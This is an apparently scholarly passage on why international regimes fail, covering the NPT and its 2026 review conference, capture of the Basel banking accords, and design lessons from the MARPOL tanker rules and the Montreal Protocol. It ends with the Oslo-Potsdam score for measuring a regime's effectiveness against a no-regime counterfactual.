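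In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. According to *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (Perera, 2026), 101 states support it. The treaty looks like the rival institution that the legitimacy account predicts, although its supporters say it complements the NPT. Joining has required little change from most members, because they had no nuclear weapons and had already promised not to acquire any. They have also stayed in the NPT, and the ban treaty obliges them to keep at least the inspections they had already accepted.

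The NPT's review conference failed in May 2026 when diplomats from 130 states talked for four weeks without agreeing on a final document, as had happened in 2015 and 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference president, Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026) reported that Russia's foreign ministry did not consider the lack of a document a tragedy. The treaty remains in force without one.

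The main obstacle was a dispute over Iran, rather than slow disarmament. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the final draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international safeguards. In 2022 Russia had objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. In 2015 the United States had blocked agreement over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction.

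Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional issue caused the deadlock each time, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Avoiding them might not have been enough in 2026, because Viet said more than one section of the draft was in difficulty. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

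Iran's objection was partly about fairness too, because two nuclear-armed states had attacked facilities that it had opened to inspectors. Many other governments answered that Iran had broken its own commitments, since the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. If more states decide that accepting inspectors does not protect them, that could damage the treaty more than slow disarmament has.

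So far, anger over disarmament has changed votes and speeches much more than nuclear policy. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the NPT, in 2003, and it mainly cited American hostility. The clearest effect on behaviour is that some states refuse to accept further restrictions. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled them out until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and Brazil has long declined the stricter inspections that most members accept. But Brazil also has enrichment technology and a nuclear submarine project that it wants to keep private, so it might have refused anyway.

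### Interests, fairness and poor results

Sceptics would say that most states stay in the NPT because they would be worse off if their neighbours built nuclear weapons. The political scientist Adam Przeworski similarly argued that domestic governments survive when people see no better alternative within reach, whether or not they consider the government legitimate. The sceptics' view would explain why decades of resentment have led to only one announced exit.

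Complaints about fairness may also hide an ordinary conflict over who gets what. States without nuclear weapons would gain from disarmament even if nobody had promised it, so they have a reason to call the treaty unfair whatever they believe. Stronger evidence that states care about fairness would be a state objecting to an unfair rule that benefits it, or dropping its objection when the procedure improves but its share does not. Researchers can test the same idea in survey experiments by describing one outcome to all respondents but telling only half that it came from a fair procedure. Young agrees with realists that power is important but does not think this makes fairness irrelevant.

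Poor results can also come before lost legitimacy. The climate convention's failure to produce results hurt its standing: after Copenhagen, many governments and campaigners decided that it could no longer produce an agreement. At the WTO, the Doha Round of trade talks stalled for years, but Sommerer and colleagues could not trace the stalemate to either of the organisation's legitimacy crises. They also point out that an institution that loses support may perform worse and then lose more support.

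The order of events can help separate cause from effect. Suppose an organisation rigs the election of its director. Trust falls that year, although the organisation's work is as good as before, and two years later members start paying late. This would suggest that lost legitimacy caused the late payments. If the organisation's main programme had failed first and trust had fallen afterwards, poor performance would be the better explanation. Researchers would need to measure trust every year, and separately from public criticism, which governments can use as a bargaining tactic.

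They could also compare members of the same organisation, since all of them see the same results. If governments that had lost trust began to pay late, while others with similar interests but unchanged trust paid on time, poor performance alone could not explain the difference. Argentina offers a rough comparison with Brazil, since it also has a nuclear industry with its own enrichment technology but, unlike Brazil, did not sign the ban treaty. Argentina also declined the stricter inspections for more than two decades, so Brazil's anger over disarmament may not have been decisive. But the two countries inspect each other's nuclear facilities through a joint agency, and each may have been waiting for the other to move first.

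## The view that regimes are captured

A regime can keep its members' trust even after a narrow group has captured it and diverted it from its public purpose. The regulated industry is suspected most often. But a powerful member state can also use an international body for its own ends, and some scholars think the body's staff can defeat its purpose on their own.

The remedy depends on who is responsible. Publishing the minutes of meetings may embarrass a lobby, but it won't stop a great power that exerts its influence in private phone calls, or change the behavior of officials who sincerely follow a bad rule.

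### Few winners, many losers

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, challenging the common assumption that governments regulate to protect the public.

One of his examples was the American quota on imported oil. By his figures, it cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices and was worth about $2.5 billion to the industry. There were about 200 million Americans, so each lost around $25 a year, too little to be worth writing to Congress about. If a hundred companies shared the gain, each would have received $25 million a year, enough to pay for lobbyists and campaign contributions. A hundred companies can also organise more easily than 200 million consumers, who can each leave the protest to someone else.

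Stigler thought the companies preferred a quota to cash because new refiners would have claimed a share of any subsidy. He therefore expected industries to ask above all for rules that keep rivals out. The quotas favoured small refiners because they had more weight in politics than in the market. The smallest received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8 per cent.

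Small firms have less help when regulators write the rules abroad and in private. In 2009 the political scientists Walter Mattli and Ngaire Woods described the conditions under which global rules are likely to serve a narrow group, which Lall (2012) summarises in *From failure to failure*. A forum is prone to capture if it meets in secret, gives outsiders little access and has no oversight. Even if the forum is open, preventing capture also requires that the people who lose from the existing rules know how those rules harm them, have allies with money, technical skill and an organisation, and agree on what to ask for instead. A consumer group with a seat at a meeting on bank capital can do little if it can't follow the formulas.

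### Exceptions for the strongest member

In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone argues that members of international organisations ordinarily follow the formal rules, which give weaker states a real say, but that the strongest member takes control informally when it thinks an important interest is at stake. It might, for instance, settle a matter with the management before the board meets.

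The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, seems to have worked this way in early 1995. The United States held less than a fifth of the votes, so it could not approve a loan alone. But the United States badly wanted to rescue Mexico, and the IMF quickly approved $17.8 billion, its largest loan until then. Several European directors abstained, partly because they had so little time to consider the loan.

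Stone thinks other members tolerate such exceptions because they want the strongest state to take part. Without them, that state might demand a larger share of the formal votes or act alone. If members knowingly accepted that bargain, an occasional exception is hard to call capture. The label fits better when exceptions begin to defeat the regime's purpose. In an earlier study of post-communist countries, Stone found that the IMF suspended its loans for shorter periods when the borrower received more American aid. A government that expects such protection has less reason to carry out the reforms it promised the IMF.

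### Officials and their rules

Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore studied how secretariats work in a 1999 article and in *Rules for the World* (2004). International officials deal with many different countries, so they rely on general rules and divide the work among specialists. Both practices are useful, but officials can start to treat following a rule as the goal, or apply it where it doesn't fit. Specialists can also each do their own part well while nobody oversees the work as a whole.

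Barnett and Finnemore's most disturbing case is Rwanda. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers there, told headquarters that an informant had described hidden weapons and preparations to kill Tutsi. Dallaire planned to seize the weapons. Officials in New York told him not to, because a raid went beyond his mandate. When mass killing began in April, the officials at first treated it as a civil war, in which peacekeepers should stay neutral. Barnett and Finnemore argue that they had learned to see it that way from the rules of peacekeeping.

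Governments share the blame with UN staff for the failure in Rwanda. Belgium withdrew its troops after Rwandan soldiers killed ten of them, and the Security Council then voted to cut the UN force to 270. Governments this reluctant might have refused a bolder request from the staff. The officials may also have feared another failed mission after Somalia, but they were not seeking private gain, so "dysfunction" is a better word here than "capture". A secretariat that invented work to keep an inactive organisation open and protect its own jobs would be closer to capture.

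### What would prove it

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers diagnose capture far too easily. They want anyone who alleges it to do three things:

1. Say what the public interest is, in terms definite enough for others to dispute.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry (or another special interest) wanted.
3. Show that the industry deliberately worked for this change, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

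Much of the evidence usually cited for capture does not establish it. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that it would increasingly take the railways' view. Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it shows only how Olney, who had a stake in the matter, expected the commission to behave.

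Evidence that a rule benefits an industry is also not enough to show capture. Stigler found that in the early 1930s American states set stricter weight limits on trucks where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed most with trains. He took this as a sign of the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report Carpenter's alternative explanation. Hauls may be short because a state is densely populated, and heavy trucks are more dangerous there, so legislators who cared only about safety might have set the same limits.

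Influence alone doesn't prove capture either, because a lobby is sometimes right. Nor does the "revolving door" between regulators and industry prove it. An official who used to work for a bank may favour it, or may know better than anyone where banks hide their risks. A researcher who uses such careers as evidence has to show that officials with this background decide differently, and that the public is worse off as a result.

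Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Suppose that, without lobbying, a rule would bring the public a net benefit of 100. If lobbying cuts that benefit to 60, capture is weak and the rule is still worth having. If lobbying turns it into a net loss of 10, capture is strong, and the public would be better off if the government abolished or replaced the rule.

Carpenter and Moss think the American Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest to meeting their demanding standard. According to Stigler, the board had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938, but Carpenter and Moss still think the proof that the airlines caused this policy is incomplete. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases of capture. It will probably miss more in international bodies that meet in secret, because secrecy helps lobbies and hides the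 evidence.

### The fight over Basel II

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors, writes international rules on how much capital banks must hold. Capital is mostly the owners' money, which absorbs losses before the bank fails. Banks tend to want less of it because borrowed money is cheaper.

The committee's first accord, Basel I (1988), required banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted for risk. Ordinary company loans had a weight of 100 per cent, so $100 million of them required $8 million of capital. A loan to a very safe company required as much capital as a loan to a risky one, which encouraged banks to choose the riskier loan because they could charge more interest on it.

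In 1998 the committee began work on a replacement, Basel II, which it finished in 2004. Its published aims were to keep at least the existing overall level of capital, make competition between banks more equal and cover more kinds of risk. Lall argues that Basel II missed all three. The committee forecast in one of its studies that capital requirements would fall by up to 26.7 per cent for banks using the most advanced method and rise by 1.7 per cent for banks using the standard one.

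Lall blames large international banks. Their main lobby, the Institute of International Finance (IIF), had been asking regulators since 1997 to let banks measure the risk of loans with their own models. Regulators were sceptical at first. Economists at the Bank of England saw "significant hurdles", and two at the Federal Reserve found that large American banks' rating systems were less advanced than people had assumed. The first draft, in 1999, had only a few paragraphs on the idea. By the middle of 2000, after more lobbying, every member of the committee supported it, and a working group was developing the method informally with the IIF.

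| Issue | Committee's earlier proposal | What the lobbies wanted | Final accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of loans | Ratings from outside agencies | Large banks' own models | Large banks may use their own models |
| Credit derivatives (contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults) | An extra capital charge | No extra charge | No extra charge |
| Top-rated securities backed by pools of loans | 20% risk weight | A lower weight | 7% for large banks using their own models |

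The last change alone cut the capital behind $100 million of these securities from $1.6 million to $560,000.

Lall argues that the large banks won because they got involved first. The IIF's managing director was a friend of the committee's chairman, and the IIF had set up a group to advise on the accord before negotiations began. Small banks and developing countries objected mostly after the second draft came out in 2001. An official of an American community banks' association recalled that the use of models was by then "already set in stone". Regulators had spent too much time on the method, and banks too much money, to start again. Nor did the accord need the kind of parliamentary approval that would have given latecomers a second chance.

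Lall rejects the view that the United States simply imposed its preferences. Many small American banks lost out too, which would be odd if American power served American banks in general.

### What the banks did not get

The political scientist Kevin Young (not the Young who studies environmental regimes) studied the archives of the same negotiations and interviewed participants for *Transnational regulatory capture* (2012). He agrees that lobbyists had unprecedented access, but finds that this access often gave them no influence. When they did have influence, they sometimes made the rules stricter.

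His doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), also covers lobbying campaigns in Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. Conflict within business strongly affected whether a campaign succeeded. Influence required several conditions at once, and the combination was fragile.

Roman Goldbach counted which proposals ended up in Basel II.

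| Who made the proposals | Accepted | Rejected | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | 28 | 17 | 62% |
| American regulators | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| Transnational banks | 17 | 26 | 40% |

The committee doesn't seem to have simply done what banks told it to. But the success rate counts every proposal equally, and permission to use their own models was probably worth more to the banks than many smaller requests. Lobbyists may also ask for more than they expect to get, which would lower their success rate even if they had considerable influence.

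### Applying the standard

The public interest is easier to define here than in most disputes, because the committee had published its aims. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that American regulation could be measured against the intent of its statute, and the accord can be measured against the committee's aims in the same way. The committee had promised to maintain the overall level of capital, but its own study forecast that capital would fall at large banks. A defender of the accord could answer that banks with safe loans should need less capital, but that was not the aim the committee had announced.

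Lall's evidence that the banks caused the shift varies by provision and is strongest on credit derivatives. The committee proposed a charge, the derivatives industry's association attacked it, and the committee dropped it. A former member later said that the industry had convinced the committee to go too far in lowering capital requirements for such trades. The evidence is weaker on banks' use of their own models, where regulators had other reasons to change the rules because Basel I was plainly crude. Regulators' early doubts about the models suggest that they might not have gone so far without the IIF, but further study could also have changed their minds.

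Young's evidence doesn't contradict this. Lall's examples all come from areas where the committee fell short of its aims, so the banks won in most of them. Young also studied the campaigns that failed. Banks may have captured the rules on derivatives and still failed in many of their other campaigns.

His finding that lobbying sometimes made rules stricter counts against capture only if the stricter rules served the public. If large banks ask for a standard that only they can afford to meet, a stricter rule is what Stigler would predict.

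Large banks probably captured some important provisions of Basel II but not the committee as a whole. Whether this was strong or weak capture is unclear. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 discredited the accord, but the European Union had only just begun to apply it and the United States had not, so the crisis can't show that Basel II was worse than no new accord.

### When regulators need the industry

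Regulators can't write sensible rules on derivatives without help from people who understand derivatives. Lall (2014), in *The Distributional Consequences of International Finance*, argues that few people outside the largest banks have this knowledge, and that some bankers know more than the officials who regulate them. Regulators therefore hire from these banks and consult their experts early. The access that looks suspicious may come from need rather than corruption, but it gives the banks the same early advantage either way.

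The Basel III talks after the crisis suggest that a lack of knowledge is only part of the problem. The IIF warned that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut output in the euro area, the United States and Japan by 3.1 per cent by 2015. A study by the committee and another international body of regulators put the loss at 0.38 per cent. Although it had this lower estimate, the committee raised the minimum for the best kind of capital only from 2 to 4.5 per cent, plus a buffer of 2.5 per cent. Lall counts this as another failure, but even without the buffer the minimum more than doubled, against the banks' wishes.

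The Basel Committee decides unanimously, so even well-informed regulators have to agree with one another. *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) uses leaked records of the positions American, British, French, German and Japanese regulators took on Basel II and III. A regulator was 30 per cent more likely to oppose a proposal if its country's leading banks opposed it. Smaller banks' views made no difference, even where those banks together had a larger share of the market.

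This could be capture, or regulators could be protecting the banks whose failure would hurt their country most. Haselmann and colleagues lean towards the banks' influence, partly because the pattern was strongest among regulators who had worked for large banks. Evidence that regulators moved between banking and government can be informative when, as here, it links their past jobs to their behaviour. But Haselmann and colleagues admit that they cannot clearly separate the two explanations, and countries that depend heavily on large banks may also hire more regulators from them.

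The committee diluted 11 of the 30 proposals in their data, especially those that would have hurt some countries' leading banks more than others'. In October 2015, for example, Andreas Dombret of the German central bank said it was reasonable to limit how far banks could cut their capital by using their own models. Thirteen months later he said one of Germany's main aims was to have no such limit. The committee adopted a limit anyway in 2017.

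A rule that suits the leading banks may be the only one that every regulator will accept. If the alternative to Basel II was to keep Basel I, a critic has to compare Basel II with Basel I, which banks had already learned to get round, not with the accord the committee could have written if it had ignored the banks. An industry's interest can also coincide with the public's, a possibility that Carrigan and Coglianese say Stigler neglected. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that destroy ozone, announced its support for international limits in 1986, when it could hope to sell substitutes. The treaty that followed suited the company and protected the ozone layer.

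## The view that regimes are badly designed

A regime can fail even when its members want it to work and no lobby has captured it, because its drafters chose rules that did not suit the problem. They may, for example, have set a sensible fishing quota but left every government to report its own catch. This explanation is more hopeful than most of its rivals, since states can usually rewrite a rule more easily than they can change their interests.

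### Five choices for the drafters

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal assume that states build institutions to further their own goals, so differences between institutions should not be random. They identify five features that drafters can vary.

| Feature | What drafters decide | A problem it can ease |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Who may join | Doubt about whether a newcomer means to cooperate |
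| Scope | Which issues to cover | Gains on one issue that go mostly to one side |
| Centralisation | Which tasks to give a common body | Uncertainty about what other members are doing |
| Control | How members vote | Too many members who could each block a decision |
| Flexibility | How members can change or suspend the rules | Shocks that nobody foresaw |

From these they derive conjectures about how states will design regimes. One is that states will restrict membership more when they are less sure of one another's preferences. Passing a demanding entry test then signals that a state values the regime, because only a state that does will make the effort.

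Suppose membership is worth 8 to a state that intends to keep the rules but only 5 to a state that intends to cheat, because the other members will eventually catch and expel the cheat. If entry requires reforms that either state would count as a loss of 6, the sincere state gains 2 by joining and the cheat would lose 1, so only the sincere state applies. If the loss were 4, both would join, and if it were 9, neither would.

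NATO requires applicants to meet political conditions and modernise their forces, which helps separate the two types. Koremenos and colleagues also cite the NPT, arguing that its opponents generally refuse to sign rather than sign and cheat. That example is weaker, because Iraq and Libya both joined and then ran secret weapons programmes, perhaps because joining required so little of them.

Another conjecture is that states will widen a regime's scope when an agreement on a single issue would divide the gains unevenly. In the made-up example below, B would reject emissions limits alone and A would reject technology aid alone, but both gain from a package that combines them.

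| | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on emissions | 6 | −2 |
| Technology aid | −2 | 5 |
| Both together | 4 | 3 |

States don't link every issue together, because each added issue means more bargaining and gives some member another chance to hold up the deal. A failure on one issue may also cause the others to fail.

The conjectures can conflict. A strong temptation to cheat is a reason to keep membership small, but a quarrel over relative gains is a reason to widen it, since a state worries less about one rival's share when many others are in the deal. If Fearon is right that most agreements involve both problems, the conjectures give drafters no clear advice about size. Koremenos and colleagues accept that their conjectures may be inconsistent, and each conjecture assumes that everything else stays the same.

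Koremenos later tested ideas of this kind in *The Continent of International Law* (2016), using a random sample of 234 treaties registered with the United Nations. Only about half of international agreements provide for formal dispute settlement. In Koremenos's data, agreements are more likely to include it when states have more reason to cheat or are less certain of what they are agreeing to. Treaties also tend to have a fixed term when their future effects are hard to predict. So drafters seem to fit many clauses to the problem a treaty addresses.

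If states design regimes rationally, badly designed ones should be uncommon, which is a problem for anyone who blames failure on bad design. But Koremenos and colleagues observe in a footnote that many efforts at design fail because states misunderstand their situation, misjudge how others will react, or make other mistakes. A sample of treaty texts can show what states wrote but not whether it worked, so it helps to compare two designs that states applied to the same problem.

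### Two sets of rules for the same tankers

The political scientist Ronald Mitchell found such a case in the rules on oil pollution from ships. After a tanker delivers its cargo, some oil clings to the tanks. Crews used to fill some of the empty tanks with sea water as ballast and wash out others, then pump the oily water into the sea before the next port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the loss at about 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or 400 tons for an average tanker. Tankers were discharging a million tons or more a year, about twice as much as accidents spilled.

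MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, is designed to reduce oil pollution in two ways. One is to limit discharges. Within 50 miles of the coast, any discharge must leave no visible trace of oil. Farther out, the limit is 60 litres per mile, and the total for a voyage in ballast must also stay below one part in 15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity. For a tanker that carries 100,000 tons, that is less than 7 tons instead of 400. If every captain obeyed, pollution from this source would almost disappear.

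The other set of rules requires equipment. Segregated ballast tanks keep ballast water away from the oil, and crude oil washing systems clean the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of sea water. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built between 1980 and 1982 needed segregated ballast tanks, and later ones needed both.

On cost alone, one would expect the discharge limits to work better than the equipment rules. The separate tanks required by the equipment rules added about $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to each voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner. Careful handling could save $17,000 a voyage in oil that would otherwise go overboard. Oil companies supported the discharge limits, and most shipping states opposed the equipment rules. But on a hired tanker, the saved oil belonged largely to the company that owned the cargo, so an independent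 shipowner had much less reason to save it.

The results were the opposite of what one would expect from the costs. Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* found "dramatically higher" compliance with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits. By 1991, more than 90 per cent of tankers carried the equipment that the treaty required for their age. Nobody could count illegal discharges as precisely, but in oil company surveys from the 1970s, even the companies' own ships discharged several times the limit on total discharges, and independent tankers discharged even more.

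Both sets of rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and both gave owners strong economic reasons to cheat. Mitchell therefore attributes the gap in compliance to how the rules were designed.

| | Discharge limits | Equipment rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | The captain, on every voyage | The owner, when building or refitting the ship |
| Who could see a breach | Air and sea patrols, or inspectors in oil-exporting ports | Inspectors in any port, and anyone involved in building the ship |
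| Who could punish it | Near the coast, the state that detected it. For the 60-litre limit, only the state where the ship was registered. For the total limit, either | Any port state that detected it, by prosecuting the owner or detaining the ship |

Patrols could miss a discharge at night, and an aircraft that found a slick could hardly prove that the discharge exceeded the limit of 60 litres a mile. Even when there was proof, the case went to the ship's flag state, which might not want to upset its shipowners. The limit on total discharges was easier to check, because a tanker that arrived to load with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its oil. But oil-exporting countries had to provide the inspectors, and delaying tankers would have disrupted those countries' own trade.

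Suppose dumping saves $5,000 a voyage and one breach in 500 leads to a conviction. A fine would have to exceed $2.5 million to deter dumping, which is more than a court is likely to impose for a routine discharge. But a missing tank is visible in every port the ship visits. Coastal states that cared about pollution no longer had to rely on the flag state, since they could hold a ship in port, where it earned nothing, until it met the standard.

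Most owners never got as far as putting an illegal tanker into service, because they needed a shipyard to build it, a classification society (a company that checks whether ships meet technical standards) to approve it, and an insurer to cover it. The rules therefore prevented most violations rather than punishing them afterward. Because these firms already inspected ships, governments did not have to create a large inspectorate. In *Heterogeneities at Two Levels* (1994), Mitchell adds that success depended on using existing differences in the parties' preferences. The equipment rules could work as long as some states cared enough to check.

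The comparison is unusually clean, but it mostly concerns compliance. Separate ballast tanks make one kind of discharge almost impossible, whereas a crew with washing equipment can still pump oil overboard. Owners might also have installed some of the washing equipment anyway, since it recovers oil they can sell. The separate tanks are stronger evidence because they cost millions of dollars and brought owners no benefit.

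### How the ozone treaty drew states in

Mitchell's study is about making shipowners comply once governments have joined a regime. The Montreal Protocol's drafters also had to make joining worthwhile, since a country could benefit without joining.

Their best-known answer was to restrict trade with non-members. Members first had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from these countries, then stop exporting to them, and the ban later extended to products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out could keep its old factories but would gradually lose foreign markets and suppliers. Producers in member countries also had less reason to fear that a rival would move to a country without controls.

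This pressure grows as more countries join. Suppose that replacing the chemicals would cost a country 6, and that trade restrictions would cost it 10 if all its trading partners were members and proportionately less if only some were. The country does better by joining only if members account for more than 60 per cent of its trade, so a treaty with only a few small members might never grow. The protocol was therefore not to take effect until at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals in 1986 had ratified it.

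Financial aid lowered the share of a country's trade that members had to account for before joining was worthwhile. Poor countries that used little of the chemicals already had an extra ten years to meet the targets, but China and India wanted more before they would join. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay the additional costs of switching to substitutes, with rich and poor countries equally represented on its governing committee. They promised $160 million for the first three years, and up to $240 million if China and India joined, which both did by 1992. In the example, a fund that covers 4 of the 6 lowers the required share to just over 20 per cent.

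Adjustable targets made the first step easier. The 1987 text required only that consumption of the main chemicals fall by half by the end of the century, which a hesitant government could accept while the science was still uncertain. Members could later speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list, by a two-thirds vote if they could not reach consensus. The decision would bind all members without further ratification. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved the date forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical still required an amendment, which bound only the states that ratified it.

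The power to outvote a member might have scared some states away, so in 1990 the members changed the voting rule to reassure them. A decision now also needed a majority among the poor countries and another among the rich. The drafters thus combined several of the features that Koremenos and colleagues describe. The package brought states in, but that does not show how much of the later fall in emissions it caused.

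Young warns that some of the most notable features of the ozone regime would not work for climate change. Customs officers can check for a short list of chemicals, but almost every traded product takes energy to make, and much of that energy comes from fossil fuels.

### Does design matter more than difficulty?

Young argues that design often matters more to a regime's effectiveness than whether the problem is benign or malign. He reasons that a poorly designed regime can disappoint even on an easy problem, as when generally friendly states failed to conserve Atlantic tuna, and that a well-designed one can succeed on a hard problem, as Cold War rivals did in Antarctica.

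Both examples can be read another way. States can be friends and still have a strong incentive to overfish, so tuna is a fairly malign problem in Underdal's sense. The Antarctic Treaty was cleverly drafted, since it set aside the dispute over territorial claims, banned military activity and let members inspect each other's stations. But when twelve states signed it in 1959, none had a practical way to make much money from the continent, so they had less temptation to break it than the Cold War setting suggests.

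The tuna commission's later history also counts against a pure design explanation. In 2008 its scientists advised a catch of at most 15,000 tonnes of bluefin in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean, but its members allowed 22,000. A year later, while a proposal to ban international trade in the fish was pending, they agreed on 13,500. The stock has since recovered. The commission had much the same powers and voting rules on both occasions, so outside pressure explains the lower limit better than design does.

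The International Regimes Database provides more support for Young's claim. Breitmeier and colleagues compared three features of regimes' rules, using average partial correlations like those reported earlier.

| Feature of the rules | Compliance | Problem change |
|---|---|---|
| Depth and density | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Legally binding form | 0.05 | −0.27 |
| Help with compliance rather than penalties | 0.04 | −0.08 |

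In regressions that also included uncertainty, malignity, voting rules and the balance of power, each step up in depth and density multiplied the odds of high compliance by about 6 and the odds of a strong contribution to solving the problem by about 2.3. Malignity had no clear effect of its own, as in the simpler models. Very shallow rules seem to be the main thing to avoid. They appeared in every combination linked to failure where they could have appeared, while the combinations linked to success were more mixed.

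Causation could run the other way, with success leading to deeper rules. Breitmeier and colleagues note that rules may become deeper as a regime matures, and members of a regime that already works have more reason to extend its rules. The finding about depth is also less useful to a drafter than Mitchell's. It gives a reason to write demanding and detailed rules, but it doesn't help the drafter decide whether to regulate a ship's discharges or its equipment.

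The result for binding form is more surprising, because governments often spend years arguing over whether a commitment will be legally binding. One explanation is that governments will bind themselves only to weak rules, and Young thinks negotiators often accept shallower provisions in exchange for hard law. But Breitmeier and colleagues found only weak signs of such a trade-off, and binding rules were still linked to smaller contributions to solving the problem after they accounted for how deep the rules were. Binding rules were part of a combination that led to success, but only on benign problems that states understood well.

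These figures give negotiators a reason to resist weakening the substance of a rule to make it binding. They don't show that states could do without treaties, because they compare binding and non-binding rules within regimes that are all based on a treaty.

### What the powerful would accept

Sceptics reply that good designs may merely be the ones that powerful states were willing to accept, in which case that willingness, not the design, explains the regimes' success. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) point out in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states rarely spend much time negotiating agreements that they expect members to keep breaking. A demanding treaty with good inspections may therefore be a sign that its members had already decided to act.

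The history of the tanker rules fits this reply quite well. In *Intentional Oil Pollution* (1993), Mitchell describes how Britain, which had moderate power and only a mild commitment to protecting the environment, first led the effort. The stronger regime came after the United States, which had far more power and commitment, took over. The shipping states accepted the equipment rules largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. Without that threat, the better design might never have been adopted.

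But American power explains why states adopted the equipment rules better than it explains why the same fleet obeyed them and broke the discharge limits. Even if the United States put more effort into enforcing the rules it had wanted, it could not have detained ships for exceeding the discharge limits, because port inspectors could not see that breach. Power probably decided which rules states adopted, and the rules then had an effect of their own.

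In other cases, design is harder to separate from power. Countries that produced most of the world's patents moved the negotiation of intellectual property rules from the World Intellectual Property Organization to the WTO, which offered better enforcement. Koremenos and colleagues treat this as states selecting a better design, but rich countries were also choosing the forum where they could threaten poorer ones with a loss of trade. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, raises a similar doubt about the spread of informal bodies that have no founding treaty. The usual design explanation is that globalisation brought problems that suit such bodies. Roger considers this explanation intuitively appealing but weak and incomplete.

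An analyst who blames a failure on bad design should be able to name a better rule that the states able to block it would have accepted at the time. Tanker regulators had such a rule available, since they eventually adopted it. Critics of the UN Security Council have proposed many better designs, and Germany and Japan have sought permanent seats for decades, but any change to the Charter needs the consent of the five current permanent members.

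## Judging failure against what would have happened anyway

All six explanations assume that the regime failed, which is often hard to establish. A treaty may have helped even if emissions rose by 10 per cent under it, because they might have risen by 40 per cent without it. A fall in emissions doesn't show that the treaty worked if cheaper technology or a recession would have lowered them anyway. Analysts who don't ask what would have happened without the regime may explain a failure that never occurred or overlook a real one.

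They therefore need a no-regime counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the regime if all else had been the same. Nobody can observe this directly. The level of emissions before the treaty would be a misleading substitute in the case of European air pollution, as Helm and Sprinz explain in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, because industry in Eastern Europe shrank after 1989, which would have reduced pollution with or without a treaty. The treaty's own target is no better as a yardstick, because governments choose it themselves and tend to pick one they can meet. Fearon argued in 1991 that researchers who cannot run experiments cannot avoid counterfactuals, and can only be open and careful about them.

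### A score from zero to one

Helm and Sprinz place a regime's actual performance on a scale that runs from what would have happened without the regime up to the collective optimum, which is what a perfect regime would achieve. Researchers call this the Oslo-Potsdam score, after the cities where Underdal and Sprinz worked.

score = (actual performance − no-regime counterfactual) / (collective optimum − no-regime counterfactual)

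Suppose emissions would have been 100 units without a regime, are 70 with it, and would be 40 under a perfect one. The regime has achieved 30 of a possible 60 units of reduction, so it scores 0.5. The table shows how the score changes with the assumptions.

| Case | No regime | Actual | Optimum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 100 | 70 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Emissions would have fallen to 80 anyway | 80 | 70 | 40 | 0.25 |
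| Emissions would have fallen to 70 anyway | 70 | 70 | 40 | 0 |
| The optimum is stricter | 100 | 70 | 20 | 0.38 |
| Emissions end up higher than without the regime | 100 | 115 | 40 | −0.25 |

Actual emissions are 70 in each of the first four rows, yet the score ranges from 0 to 0.5. A negative score means the regime made matters worse. This could happen if firms raised production during the talks because they expected a treaty to base their quotas on past output. Helm and Sprinz expect scores normally to fall between 0 and 1, but they criticise an earlier scale of Underdal's for stopping at zero, because a harmful regime then got the same score as a useless one.

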